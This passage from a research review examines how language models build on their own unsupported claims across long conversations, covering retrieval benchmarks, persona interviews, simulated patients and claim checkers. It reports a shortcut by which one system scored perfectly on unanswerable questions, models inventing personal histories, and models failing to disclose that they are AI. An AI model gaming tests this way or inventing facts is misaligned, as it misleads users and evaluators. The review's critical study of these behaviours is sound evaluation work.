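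Katsis and colleagues count an answer as faithful if it agrees with the passages or with earlier turns. This rule is reasonable in their benchmark because people have corrected the earlier turns. In a live conversation, the same rule would count the claim about a free replacement battery as faithful, because it agrees with the earlier guess about the warranty.

### Questions the documents cannot answer

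Some questions in *MTRAG* have no answer in the document collection. A model gets full marks for abstaining on these questions and none for answering them. It also gets no marks if it abstains on a question that the documents do answer.

Scores dropped sharply on the unanswerable questions. In this part of the test, the models received no passages with those questions, so they can't have misread a document. They had only the conversation and their training to draw on, and they often answered anyway. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B scored low but did better than models from other families. The smaller Llama models scored higher on these questions only because they abstained too often, including when they had been given the answer. At most 65 of the 842 tasks are unanswerable, so these results are less precise than the size of the benchmark suggests.

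The successor, *MTRAG-UN* (2026), concentrates on difficult turns. Its 666 conversations include unanswerable questions, questions too vague to answer without clarification, questions that depend on earlier turns, and cases where the user didn't understand the previous answer or disagrees with it. SemEval-2026 Task 8, a competition, builds on both benchmarks. *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Elchafei, Emam and colleagues, 2026) describes two of its three parts: Task A tests the search alone, and Task C tests the search and the answer together. In Task B, the organisers supply the passages and the systems only write the answer.

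*RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that won Task B against 25 other teams. Seven models each wrote an answer, and GPT-4o-mini chose the one that the passages supported best. The system scored 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.64 for the organisers' strongest system.

The winners also found a serious flaw in the test. All 97 unanswerable questions came with no passages, so a system could recognise them by that alone. Their system replied "I don't have an answer" whenever the passages were missing and got all 97 right. This doesn't show that the system can read a passage and notice that the answer isn't there. In ordinary use, a retriever nearly always returns something, such as the warranty page for another product. Bondarenko and colleagues recommend that future tests include irrelevant passages with the unanswerable questions.

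A model may not abstain even when it has nothing to read. The team's own small model, Meno-Lite-0.1, abstained on only 54% of the unanswerable questions when it ran without the automatic reply, which was still substantially better than the larger Qwen2.5-32B. The instructions matter too. The team had Gemini write instructions and then revise them after criticising its own answers, but the revised version made results worse because it encouraged models to answer without enough evidence.

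The winning system scored 0.37 on vague questions and 0.79 on answerable ones. The right response to a vague question is usually to ask what the user means, but GPT-4o-mini sometimes chose a confident answer instead. Even when a model picks the answer best supported by the passages, that answer may address a different question from the one the user meant.

Neither *MTRAG* nor the competition shows whether models abstain less after making things up themselves. He, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closer in *InteractionBench*, because each system they test builds the conversation history from its own replies. They recorded seven voice assistants in August and September 2026, including GPT-Live, GPT-Realtime and Gemini Live. Ten of the conversations last 22 to 24 turns and cover everyday tasks such as a grocery list or a road trip. These ten contain 52 test questions, six of which ask for something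 the user never said. For example, one asks which shop the user should go to when the user hasn't named any, and an assistant fails if it names a shop.

On average, the seven systems passed 40% of the tests that asked for facts never given. That average includes three open models that passed only 14–35% of all the test questions, compared with 67–88% for the other four systems. Some failures were also missing replies, which don't mislead anyone. These made up 10 of GPT-Realtime's 17 failures across the 52 questions.

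Another set of questions asked the assistant why it had said something it had never said. The three commercial systems rejected the false premise in 15 of 18 cases, and the open models did so in only 2 of 17. Accepting the premise adds a commitment the assistant never made, much as answering a question about the imaginary cat did.

He and colleagues don't report whether the assistants did worse as the conversations went on. The user also keeps supplying new facts, so the evidence grows. The results show that invented answers still occur in long conversations with recent systems, but they don't show that earlier invented answers caused later ones.

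### A question in pieces

A model can also do worse in a conversation because the user hasn't told it everything yet. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by dividing 600 tasks normally given in one message into short pieces, which a simulated user revealed one turn at a time.

In one task, the user asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will calculate three hours. The correct answer is five, because melting leaves Jay with only 12 more snowballs each hour. The early answer was a reasonable calculation from what the user had said, but it relied on the assumption that nothing else mattered.

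Laban and colleagues compared three ways of giving the model the same information. The full version gave it the original task, the list version gave it all the pieces in one message, and the piecemeal version gave it the pieces over several turns. The list version was there to check whether dividing and rewording the task caused the drop in performance, in which case models would do badly with the list as well.

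On average, the 15 models scored 5% lower on the list version than on the full version, and 39% lower on the piecemeal version. They ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and the better models lost about as much as the smaller ones. The task most like document work was to summarise about twenty documents with citations. On that task, GPT-4.1's score fell from 26.5 to 13.3 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 31.2 to 24.9.

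Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's best runs on a task were only somewhat worse in the piecemeal version, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. The researchers identified four causes: models proposed complete answers too early and filled the gaps with assumptions, relied too much on their earlier wrong answers, gave too much weight to the first and last turns, and wrote overly long answers. Long answers contained more assumptions, and the researchers think a model can then confuse its own earlier words with what the user asked for. The speaker's assistant made a similar mistake when it attributed its guess to the product sheet.

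The 39% drop therefore doesn't measure compounding, because it starts with missing information. But reliance on earlier wrong answers is a form of feedback, and one of the team's additional tests gives an idea of its size. In that test, the user ended the piecemeal conversation by repeating all the information in one message, which contained the same list as the list version.

| Version, on four of the tasks | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
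|---|---|---|
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, then everything repeated | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Repeating everything recovered about half of the loss. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than it did with the list alone, and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower, although both had already had several chances to answer. The earlier conversation must account for the remaining gap. It contained the models' premature answers, but it also made the input longer and included the user's scattered messages, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the wrong answers.

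### Poor searches or poor use of what they find

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, Handa and Azad (2026) added a retriever to this design. They used 750 questions that require several facts, such as one about a show whose creator also voices a certain character. A simulated user gives one clue per turn, and the system searches the collection before each answer. The ten models include GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 100 for how closely its words match the correct answer.

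Without a retriever, the average score fell from 23.0 for the full question to 19.0 when the clues came one at a time, a drop of 17%. With a retriever, scores were much higher but still fell, by 11.7% when the search used all the user's messages so far and by 16.3% when it used only the latest.

The list version is more informative here than in the earlier study. Changing from the full question to a list of clues changes the wording of the query but not the information in it, and there is still only one turn. If the score falls at that step, and falls much less without a retriever, the search has probably suffered from the new wording. The step from the list to separate turns then adds the effects of the conversation. The differences that Handa and Azad report give these average scores:

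| Search method | Full question | All clues in one message | One clue per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 20.5 | 19.0 |
| BM25 | 36.5 | 24.8 | 30.0 |
| HippoRAG2 | 50.6 | 43.5 | 43.8 |
| HippoRAG | 45.6 | 44.2 | 40.8 |

BM25 looks for passages that share words with the query. Rewording lowered its score by 11.7 points, compared with 2.5 without a retriever, so most of the loss came from bad searches. Its score partly recovered over several turns because each turn allowed another search. HippoRAG first has a language model pick out the names in the question, which makes it less sensitive to changes in wording. Its score fell only slightly with rewording, but dropped a further 3.4 points when the clues arrived separately.

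Averaged over all seven search methods, rewording lowered scores by 5.8 points, and spreading the clues over several turns raised them again by 0.6. Earlier wrong answers could still have done harm that the scoring hides, because each conversation gets the score of its best answer, whenever that answer came. A model that gave a good answer at turn 3 and a worse one at turn 4 would lose no points. More turns also give the model more chances to score well.

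Handa and Azad found that the piecemeal conversation scored 11.6 points lower than the full question, even when both had retrieved every passage needed. They conclude that the models fail to combine evidence from different turns.

A simpler reason may be that the model never had all the passages it needed together, if they came up in different turns. According to the formula for the set-up, the model receives all the earlier messages but only the latest passages. Repeating all the clues in one message fully restored the scores for some search methods, including HippoRAG. The earlier wrong answers were still in the history at that point, so they did little lasting harm in those cases.

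The study also provides little evidence about false details in search queries. Queries that used the history contained only the user's messages, so a detail the assistant invented could enter a query only if the user repeated it, and this simulated user was working through a prepared list of clues.

### A complete question after several answers

In *KnowMT-Bench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of missing information by asking complete questions. They collected 801 questions about medicine, finance and law, each with a checked answer. One asks which extra documents drivers in Northern Ireland need to tax a vehicle. They asked a model each question twice in the same wording, once by itself and once at the end of a conversation of two to five turns. The model itself answered the earlier questions in the conversation, which led up to the last one without giving away its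 answer.

The researchers split each final answer into individual statements and compared them with the checked answer. Their factual score, out of 100, combines the share of the model's statements that the checked answer supports with the share of the required facts that the model included. A separate hallucination score counts contradictions, so lower is better.

After a conversation, the factual score fell in 11 of the 12 models, and the hallucination score rose in 11. GPT-4o's factual score fell only from 28.8 to 27.6, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 23.8 to 19.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination score rose from 3.0 to 4.3. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which reason before answering, also got worse on both measures.

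These figures make the models look less accurate than they were. Nine of the 12 models included more of the required facts after a conversation. Their factual scores fell because they also wrote more statements that the checked answer didn't support, many of which were probably true but irrelevant. The share of statements that contradicted the checked answer rose in every model, but usually only slightly, from 6.9% to 7.1% for GPT-4o and from 9.1% to 10.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

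Longer conversations didn't produce consistently lower factual scores. Feedback from earlier answers would normally do more damage after four answers than after one, so this result counts against strong compounding. Chen and colleagues suspected that the content of the earlier answers mattered instead. To test this, they replaced weaker models' earlier answers with answers by GPT-4o and asked the same final question. The weaker models' final answers were then more factual and had fewer contradictions.

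This test comes closest, among those here on documents and specialist knowledge, to isolating the effect of a model's own earlier answers, because it changed the history and kept the questions the same. But GPT-4o's answers were more concise as well as more accurate, and a model that continues in a concise style would make fewer stray statements and get a higher factual score. The answers may also have contained correct facts that the weaker model didn't know and could reuse. Chen and colleagues conclude that noise in a model's own history is the main cause of the decline, but the improvement could have come partly from better style or useful information.

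They also tested whether documents would help, using Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024:

| Set-up | Factual score | Hallucination score |
|---|---|---|
| No documents, question alone | 19.67 | 3.57 |
| No documents, after a conversation | 17.15 | 3.77 |
| Documents, question alone | 42.92 | 1.98 |
| Documents at the last turn only | 42.55 | 2.43 |
| Documents at every turn, search by latest question | 43.15 | 2.14 |
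| Documents at every turn, search by whole conversation | 39.97 | 2.48 |

Documents more than doubled the factual score. With a new search at every turn, the score was only 0.23 points higher after a conversation than for the question alone. Chen and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the decline, but the hallucination score was still slightly worse than without a conversation.

The fourth row is more relevant to an assistant that has already made things up, because the model answered the earlier questions without documents and received passages only at the end. This ungrounded history lowered its factual score by only 0.37 points, compared with 2.52 when it had no documents at all. Its hallucination score still rose from 1.98 to 2.43, a larger increase than without documents. The passages helped the model find the right facts, but its answers contained more contradictions after a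 conversation than without one.

Using the whole conversation as the query lowered the factual score by about three points compared with using only the latest question, which agrees with what Katsis and colleagues found. The search was unusually easy because the retriever searched only the reference material for each question. It could return a less useful passage but never one about the wrong product. An invented detail in the query could do more harm when searching a company's full collection.

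Chen and colleagues also tried telling Llama 3.3 70B to rely mainly on its own knowledge instead of the conversation. The factual score rose from 21.2 to 23.1, but the hallucination score also rose, from 4.25 to 4.34.

### The same documents with a corrected history

Compounding errors and missing information both make long conversations worse, and the experiments that give information piece by piece do not separate the two effects. The test with GPT-4o's answers and the repeated message at the end of Laban and colleagues' conversations come closer. Both suggest that a model's earlier answers do some harm even when the final question is complete, but neither changes the errors while keeping everything else the same.

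A better experiment would apply the test suggested for the speaker's product sheet to a model's own mistakes. The model would answer several prepared questions about a fixed set of documents. Researchers would then copy each conversation and correct only the unsupported claims, keeping the length and style the same. Where the documents don't settle a question, the corrected answer would say so. Both versions would end with the same complete question and the same passages, so if the model made more unsupported claims after the original answers than after the corrected ones, the earlier errors would be the cause.

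The prepared questions would have to make sense in both versions, so the first round would leave out the customer's part in spreading the mistake. A second round could let a simulated customer react to each answer and measure how much the customer's reactions add.

The researchers could also repeat the experiment with a new search before the final answer. If the gap between the two versions grew, the likely reason would be that false details in the history led the search to the wrong passages. To measure the effect of missing information, they could keep the corrected history and give the details of the final question over several turns instead of all at once.

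Half of the final questions should have no answer in the documents. When the passages contain the answer, the results for Qwen-2.5-7B suggest that the model mostly follows them over what it said earlier. When they don't, the model's earlier guess may be the only text in its input that seems to answer the question, so compounding is likely to be strongest in these cases. Existing tests of abstention either use histories that people have corrected or have no corrected version to compare with.

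## Characters with a short profile and fifty questions

Some chat models answer as a person instead of an assistant. They play patients for medical students to question, survey respondents, and companions. The developer usually gives the model a profile of the character, which may be only a paragraph long. This profile is the grounding set, and as with the speaker's product sheet, questions soon go beyond what it covers.

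Suppose a profile describes Ruth, a fictional 58-year-old nurse who lives in Leeds and has two sons. The model can use the profile to answer what she does for a living, but not which hospital she works at, who her manager is or how she gets to work. A support assistant can reply that the product sheet doesn't cover a point, but Ruth would sound odd saying that her profile doesn't name her manager, because a real nurse would know. The role therefore gives the model a reason to invent details, and its later answers have to fit them.

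### An interview modelled on interrogation

In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) tested how such characters hold up under long questioning. They took the idea from a declassified CIA report on the Hungarian secret police, whose interrogators exposed false identities by asking connected follow-up questions, confronting people with outside facts and making them recount events again.

The interview starts with ten questions on topics such as year of birth, education and children, taken from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. GPT-5 then asks 40 more, each based on the earlier answers. Its instructions tell it to move from the employer's name to the job title, the manager, the office location and the route to work, so it soon asks for details that a short profile doesn't contain. If the character mentions its profile or says that something is "not specified", GPT-5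 has to ask who prepared its background documentation. The character then answers the first ten questions again.

Kim and colleagues calculate three scores from 0 to 1, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Internal consistency combines how often the character gives a substantive answer with how rarely it contradicts itself. External consistency combines how often the character mentions things that can be checked by web search with how rarely the results contradict what it said about them. Retest consistency is the share of the ten opening questions to which the character gives the same answer when asked again.

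The team tested ten characters from each of eight groups. From Character.ai, a commercial service, they chose characters based on public figures. OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM are models that researchers trained to play characters. The other five groups ran on Gemini 3 Flash, which received background material about each character. One of these groups, Twin 2K 500, imitates real people who had answered more than 500 survey questions. For comparison, 63 people took the same interview, answering as themselves.

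| Group | Substantive answers | Turns without contradiction | Internal consistency | External consistency | Retest consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Character.ai | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| DeepPersona | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
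| Descriptive Persona | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

No group matched the humans on all three scores. Five of the eight groups contradicted themselves less often than the humans, but the humans came first on internal consistency because they gave more substantive answers. They had whole lives to draw on, so they could answer without making anything up. A character with a short profile can match their 86% only by inventing details.

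None of the scores measures how much a character invented. Kim and colleagues designed the test to work without the profile so that they could include commercial services that keep their profiles private. The web searches don't measure invention either, because they leave out claims about the speaker. If Ruth names a real hospital as her employer, the search can confirm that the hospital exists, but nobody checks her employer against the profile.

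### Three answers that cannot all be true

One character was asked for its spouse's name as written on the marriage certificate and gave a full name. It later said that this person had died in October 2004, and later still that the date on the certificate was 27 June 2018. Any two of these answers can be true together. For instance, the character could have been widowed in 2004 and married someone else in 2018. All three can't be true, because the certificate would then record a marriage to someone who had died years earlier. A check that compares answers two at a time would therefore miss the contradiction.

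Inventing details without contradiction gets harder as a conversation goes on, because each new detail has to fit every combination of earlier ones. Ten claims form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and 50 claims form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. The claims in most of these combinations are unrelated, but a character that invents at a steady rate would still have more and more chances to contradict itself.

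Internal and retest consistency fell slightly in most groups as the interviews got longer. Kim and colleagues think this was probably because the interview history took up much of the models' input. The growing number of earlier claims may also be a reason, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

They also asked the opening questions again in a new conversation. OpenCharacter gave the same answers 59% of the time, compared with 14% at the end of the long interview. For Consistent LLM the figures were 31% and 14%. Both models were inconsistent even without the interview, and the interview seems to have made them worse. This could be due to its length or to what the characters had said in it. Character.ai gave the same answers only 55% of the time in a new conversation, so most of its inconsistency didn't come from the interview.

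### What the score gives for "I don't know"

Internal consistency is the harmonic mean of two shares, which is a kind of average that stays low if either of them is low. Write A for the share of turns with a substantive answer and N for the share of turns without a contradiction, counted from the turn after the first substantive answer:

internal consistency = 2 × A × N / (A + N)

A character that never contradicts itself but abstains on 40% of turns has A = 0.6 and N = 1, so it scores 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75. Because the formula is symmetric in A and N, a character that answers everything but contradicts itself in 40% of turns also scores 0.75. A character that answers everything and invents details scores 1.0 if it never contradicts itself.

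Character.ai contradicted itself in 25% of turns, compared with 3% for Descriptive Persona, yet it scored higher on internal consistency because it gave more substantive answers. A system can therefore raise its score by inventing details, and raises it most when those details are consistent with one another.

Kim and colleagues count evasion against a character because evasive answers are "zero-utility data" that contain nothing to check. Without the penalty, a character that refused every question would look perfectly consistent. The studies that introduced OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM reported high consistency, but in the interviews both systems often gave answers unrelated to the question.

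The penalty is right for irrelevant answers and for refusals to answer questions that the profile settles. It is also right when an openly fictional character refuses to answer, since that character only has to be believable. But if the character stands in for a real person, abstaining may be the only accurate response. The real people whose answers make up Twin 2K 500 responded to hundreds of survey questions, but probably none about their manager's name. The characters based on them scored only 0.53, partly because they refused to elaborate and partly because they gave irrelevant answers. Kim and colleagues don't separate the two, so we can't tell how much of the low score was deserved.

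A developer who has the profile could use a fairer measure, which gives a point for an answer that the profile supports and a point for abstaining when the profile is silent. *MTRAG* scores unanswerable questions about documents in much the same way. Suppose that Ruth's profile settles ten of 50 questions, and that two versions of her answer those ten correctly:

| What Ruth does with the other 40 questions | Internal consistency | Share of responses that fit the evidence |
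|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Invents without contradicting herself | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The two measures rank the versions in opposite orders. The version that never invents anything would score about as well on internal consistency as Consistent LLM did with its irrelevant answers.

With a longer profile, a model less often has to choose between inventing an answer and abstaining. In a smaller experiment, GPT-5 spent the whole interview on one topic, such as the character's work. The Twin 2K 500 character mostly stopped giving substantive answers about work, and its internal consistency fell from 0.63 to as low as 0.11. The Character.ai character kept answering but contradicted itself more, and its consistency fell from 0.75 to between 0.49 and 0.60, depending on the topic. Kim and colleagues conclude that it was improvising details its profile didn't contain. The Nemotron character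 had a broader profile, and its consistency never fell below 0.88. The experiment included only one character from each group, so these results are only suggestive.

### Training a character to stay consistent

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to play a chat partner, a student and a patient in counselling. They did this partly because simulated patients with depression often became cheerful after only a few turns. During training, a larger Llama model judged whether each line the character spoke contradicted the profile. Lines that didn't contradict it earned a reward.

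Compared with the untrained model, consistency with the profile rose by 58.5% for the chat partner, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient. Consistency also stayed high in longer conversations.

These gains don't show whether the trained model invented less. One sample conversation, generated without this training, features Ethan, a 27-year-old from Wisconsin who works for a brewery and tries to reduce its environmental impact. In his first line, he says he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works for a search-and-rescue charity, which the judge marks as a contradiction. When his partner asks about a memorable rescue, he describes going down a cliff on a rope to reach a hiker with a broken leg. The judge marks this too, because his profile doesn't mention such work.

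His partner then asks how he joined the charity. Ethan replies that a mentor introduced him and they have worked together for over five years. This time the judge finds no contradiction, because the answer suits someone who cares about nature and his community. It also accepts his next two answers, about the charity's educational programmes and the people it works with. The judge checks each line without the rest of the conversation, so it can't detect that the charity came from an earlier invention. Three of Ethan's five lines pass, although all five describe a career he doesn't have.

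Training with this judge might reduce some invention. A model that learned not to claim a rescue career would have no reason to describe the charity. But a model could equally learn to invent details that suit the profile. Ethan grew up exploring lakes with his family, so the judge would probably accept his description of a particular canoe trip with his father, even though the profile mentions no such trip. Abdulhai and colleagues measured contradictions and didn't count unsupported details, so their results can't show which of these the model learned.

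The trained model could also have avoided contradictions by giving fewer relevant answers. In the *PICON* interviews, where these models appear as Consistent LLM, they contradicted themselves in only 4% of turns but gave a substantive answer in only 20%. Training may not be the cause, because nobody interviewed the untrained model for comparison and the interrogation differed greatly from the conversations used in training.

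Abdulhai and colleagues also warn that people could draw wrong conclusions if they took consistent characters for faithful representations of real populations.

### Simulated patients and missing symptoms

According to *PatientAct* (2026), the simple descriptions in early patient simulators led models to improvise information such as the patient's beliefs, and later designs used more structured profiles that included those beliefs.

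*Patient-Zero* (2025) describes a simulated patient that can add to its own history. A checker compares each proposed reply with the patient's profile and memory of the conversation, and rejects contradictions. New details that don't contradict either can enter the memory. Suppose the profile doesn't mention allergies and the patient claims to be allergic to penicillin. Once the claim is in the memory, the checker would reject a later reply that denied it. This makes the patient more coherent, but it keeps the unsupported claim in U_t and makes it harder to withdraw.

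Other designs try to stop the character from inventing details. *MentalHospital* (2026) instructs its patient not to make up facts, diagnoses or treatment histories, and to list the evidence for each reply. *MoBayes* (2026), a study of a diagnostic system, uses a simulated patient that answers "I don't know" by default when asked about anything outside its profile.

An invented symptom can spoil a test of a diagnostic system. Suppose, for illustration, that two diseases are equally likely and that fever is four times as common in the first as in the second. If the patient's profile doesn't mention fever but the model playing the patient says "yes, I've had a fever", a system that reasons correctly will raise the probability of the first disease from 50% to 80%, whereas "I don't know" would have left it at 50%. If the patient has the second disease, the test will count the diagnosis as the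 system's mistake, although the invented symptom caused it.

Abstention has a drawback here too. Real patients usually know whether they have had a fever, so a simulated patient that keeps answering "I don't know" gives a student poor practice. Adding the missing symptoms to the profile before the interview would be better, because the patient could then give answers that agree with the disease.

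*VeriSim* (2026), which presents a competing simulator, warns that a model told to play a patient with memory loss might invent a timeline that contradicts the medical record. The example is hypothetical, but a patient who can't remember when an operation took place is different from one who confidently gives the wrong year.

### A model with a childhood

An ordinary assistant can invent a personal life even when it has no character profile to follow. In *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, Chen (2026) gave a reasoning model messages written as if by a user who describes a personal experience and asks it to respond in kind. The model made up a life history of its own in 39% of its reasoning texts and 36% of its replies, with details such as pets, a working-class childhood and a recent breakup. Chen doesn't name the model used in this test.

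The result depended heavily on the conversation. In an earlier attempt, the messages asked for support but didn't describe an experience that would invite a similar story in return, and the rate was close to zero, so the 40% rate doesn't show how often models do this in everyday use.

The instructions also affected how often the model invented a past. The rate fell from 39% with the original prompt to 22% with a plain assistant prompt, which suggests that the original prompt encouraged the inventions, but instructions to play a role weren't the only cause. When Chen added an instruction saying that the model has no past, the rate fell from 39% to 1%. An unrelated rule had no such effect, which suggests that the content of the instruction made the difference.

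This looks like an easy and effective remedy for an assistant, but it wouldn't work for Ruth, who is supposed to have a past. Her developer could tell the model to treat anything outside her profile as unknown. Chen's experiment doesn't show whether a model would follow that instruction, which requires it to distinguish the details in the profile from those it has added.

Chen argues that a model that invents a past deceives its users, even if they aren't harmed in any other way. Chen also tested whether the inventions made users dependent on the model, but the evidence from 19 conversations was too weak to tell. The results don't show whether one invented memory led to others.

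### When an invented life misleads

A model can legitimately invent details when everyone involved knows the character is fictional. Someone who asks it to play a detective wants it to make up an office, a partner and a past. It can then reasonably aim for consistency, because the reader wants the partner to keep the same name and there is no real partner to misrepresent.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar limit. Its design rules for chat models forbid invented personal information by default, such as claims to have a body, a home or hobbies, but an adult who knows they are talking to a model can lift the ban by asking for role-play. Another rule requires models to disclose that they are AI when users seem to treat them as real people. The 26 models tested broke this rule in 63% of checks, and Grok-4.7, which had the lowest overall rate of violations, broke it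 in 53%. Rates in everyday use are probably lower, because the team selected messages to which older models had responded badly.

Knowing that a character is artificial doesn't help much if people use its answers as evidence about someone real. A company may know that its survey respondents are models and still change a product because of complaints in several of their answers. If the profiles contained nothing about the product, the complaints came from the model. More respondents would produce more invented answers without adding evidence about customers.

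Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, describes what happened when OpenAI models wrote about a real person, Renze herself. In 2025, GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini-high drafted a book of 366 short first-person entries about her life, one for each day of the year. The models received a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day, but not the records of her life. She later had an AI model compare the main scene in each entry with her memoirs, talks and other records:

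| Result | Entries |
|---|---|
| The records confirm the scene | 12 |
| The setting or people are real, but the scene is invented | 227 |
| The records contain nothing like it | 108 |
| The records contradict it | 19 |

In all, 354 scenes (97%) lacked support. Some may still have happened, since nobody records everything. An AI model assigned the labels, and Renze was both the author and the subject of the study. Two other AI raters each checked a sample of 60 entries and confirmed that very few scenes had support, though they often disagreed about which kind of failure an entry showed.

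Some false details recurred. Up to five entries mention children Renze doesn't have, and up to five describe a car accident that never happened. The models might have copied these details from earlier entries in the same chat or invented them separately. Only 19 entries contradicted the records, so a check for contradictions alone would have missed 335 of the 354 unsupported scenes.

Renze also had newer models write entries again. With the same inputs as before, every scene lacked support. With more evidence, in the form of excerpts from her records, 83% still did.

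## Why checks on single answers miss the problem

A check for contradictions would have missed most of the invented scenes in Renze's book. A check for support is stricter because it rejects any claim the evidence doesn't back. Developers can automate this check, and they often run it on one answer at a time. How well it works in a long conversation depends largely on what it accepts as evidence.

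### From an answer to a score

A support checker typically uses a language model to split an answer into claims and decide whether the evidence supports each one. A program then calculates a score, usually the share of claims that are supported. FActScore, a checker from 2023, works this way. According to Lewis and colleagues, it compares each claim with a fixed document and doesn't use the earlier turns.

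Splitting an answer into separate claims matters because one sentence can contain both a fact and a guess. "The warranty lasts two years and covers the battery" would score 50% if the evidence supported only one of its two claims. A judge that gives the whole answer a single verdict may overlook the guess because the rest is right.

People overlook such guesses too. When Lewis and colleagues' annotators labelled 227 answers claim by claim, they disagreed with the original labels on about 60. In 52 of these, they found something unverifiable in an answer that had originally passed. Of those 52 answers, 34 contained unsupported or contradicted claims, and the rest contained opinions or expressions of uncertainty. Labelling each claim separately may have made the annotators read more closely, though their instructions also differed from the original ones.

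The share of commitments without support can fall even when the assistant has corrected nothing. In the speaker conversation, it fell from 67% after turn 5 to 57% after turn 6 only because the assistant gave the correct weight.

### Three checks on the speaker conversation

Suppose the speaker conversation has a seventh turn, in which the customer asks how long the battery is covered. The assistant replies, "Two years from purchase."

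The table compares three checkers, each of which applies its rule without mistakes. The first checks the assistant's assertions against the product sheet. The second also accepts support from the conversation history. The third uses only the sheet but checks presuppositions as well as assertions.

| Turn | Claim in the answer | Sheet only | Sheet or history | Sheet only, with presuppositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
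| 1 | The battery lasts 12 hours | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | The warranty covers the battery | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 3 | The maker fits a new battery if the customer posts the speaker | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 4 | A replacement after 20 months is free | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 5 | The sheet contains the battery cover | Fail | Depends on the splitting | Fail |
| 6 | The speaker weighs 540 grams | Pass | Pass | Pass |
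| 7 | The cover lasts two years from purchase | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The checker that accepts the history as evidence rejects the guess at turn 2, because the history then contains only the customer's question about it. By turn 4 the guess is in the history, so the checker accepts the free replacement, which follows from it. The result at turn 5 depends on how the checker splits the answer. If it drops the words "according to the sheet", the history supports the remaining claim, and the claim passes. If it keeps them, it has to check the sheet, which doesn't mention the cover, and the claim fails.

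The sheet-only checker catches all four unsupported claims from the original conversation but passes turn 7, because "two years from purchase" matches the fifth fact on the sheet. The third checker also extracts the presupposition that the battery is covered, and that presupposition fails the check.

The checker has to read the answer together with the question to find that presupposition. It therefore needs the conversation history to interpret the answer, but it doesn't have to accept the history as evidence.

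### Histories that count as evidence

Some published checks accept earlier conversation as support for a claim. In *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression*, Ali, Zoabi and colleagues (2026) mainly describe a way to stop image models from mentioning absent objects, but they also ran a test on FaithDial, a set of conversations about Wikipedia passages. They used Claude as the judge and instructed it to accept a claim if either the passage or the dialogue history supports it, including "things already said in the conversation". An answer fails for its content only if it introduces facts found in neither. The rule doesn't distinguish the user's earlier messages from the assistant's.

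Once an invented claim is in the conversation history, the judge can therefore accept it as evidence for itself when the assistant repeats it. As with the similar rule in *MTRAG*, using the history as evidence is fairly safe for FaithDial's human-corrected conversations, but not for a live assistant.

*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a Korean benchmark for checkers of financial chatbots, also counts the conversation history as evidence, along with the retrieved passages. It does so because new passages replace the old ones at every turn, as in *MTRAG*, so the text an earlier answer was based on may no longer be available.

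From the fourth turn onwards, some of the benchmark's simulated users ask the assistant to reconfirm something it said earlier. Those earlier statements are reliable because GPT-4o wrote them from the right passages and people reviewed the test conversations before the researchers planted any errors. In ordinary use, the earlier statement may be invented, as it was when Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese*, a case it had made up, was real. An assistant that repeats its invention is still fully consistent with the conversation history.

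The benchmark's definitions also conflict. The general rule accepts support from the conversation history, but the definition of an unverifiable claim mentions only the passages. A claim that appears only in the history is therefore acceptable under the general rule but a hallucination under the definition.

### Facts that only the user knows

Checking answers one at a time can be enough. The third checker in the table works this way and would catch every unsupported claim in the speaker conversation. If a developer ran it on every answer and blocked each failure, unsupported claims could enter U_t only through the checker's own mistakes. Per-turn checks miss the problem when they treat the history as evidence, ignore presuppositions or examine only a sample, as *HalluHard*'s judge does.

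However, a check against the documents alone also rejects answers that rely on facts the user supplied. Suppose the customer says they bought the speaker on 3 March 2025 and asks when the warranty ends. The correct answer is 3 March 2027, but the checker rejects it because the sheet contains no purchase date. An assistant that had to pass this check could say very little about the customer's situation.

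The checker therefore has to accept some claims from the history, and to choose them it must trace each one back to whoever introduced it. If it accepted everything the user says, it would accept the claim about the battery cover at turn 3, when the customer repeats the assistant's guess.

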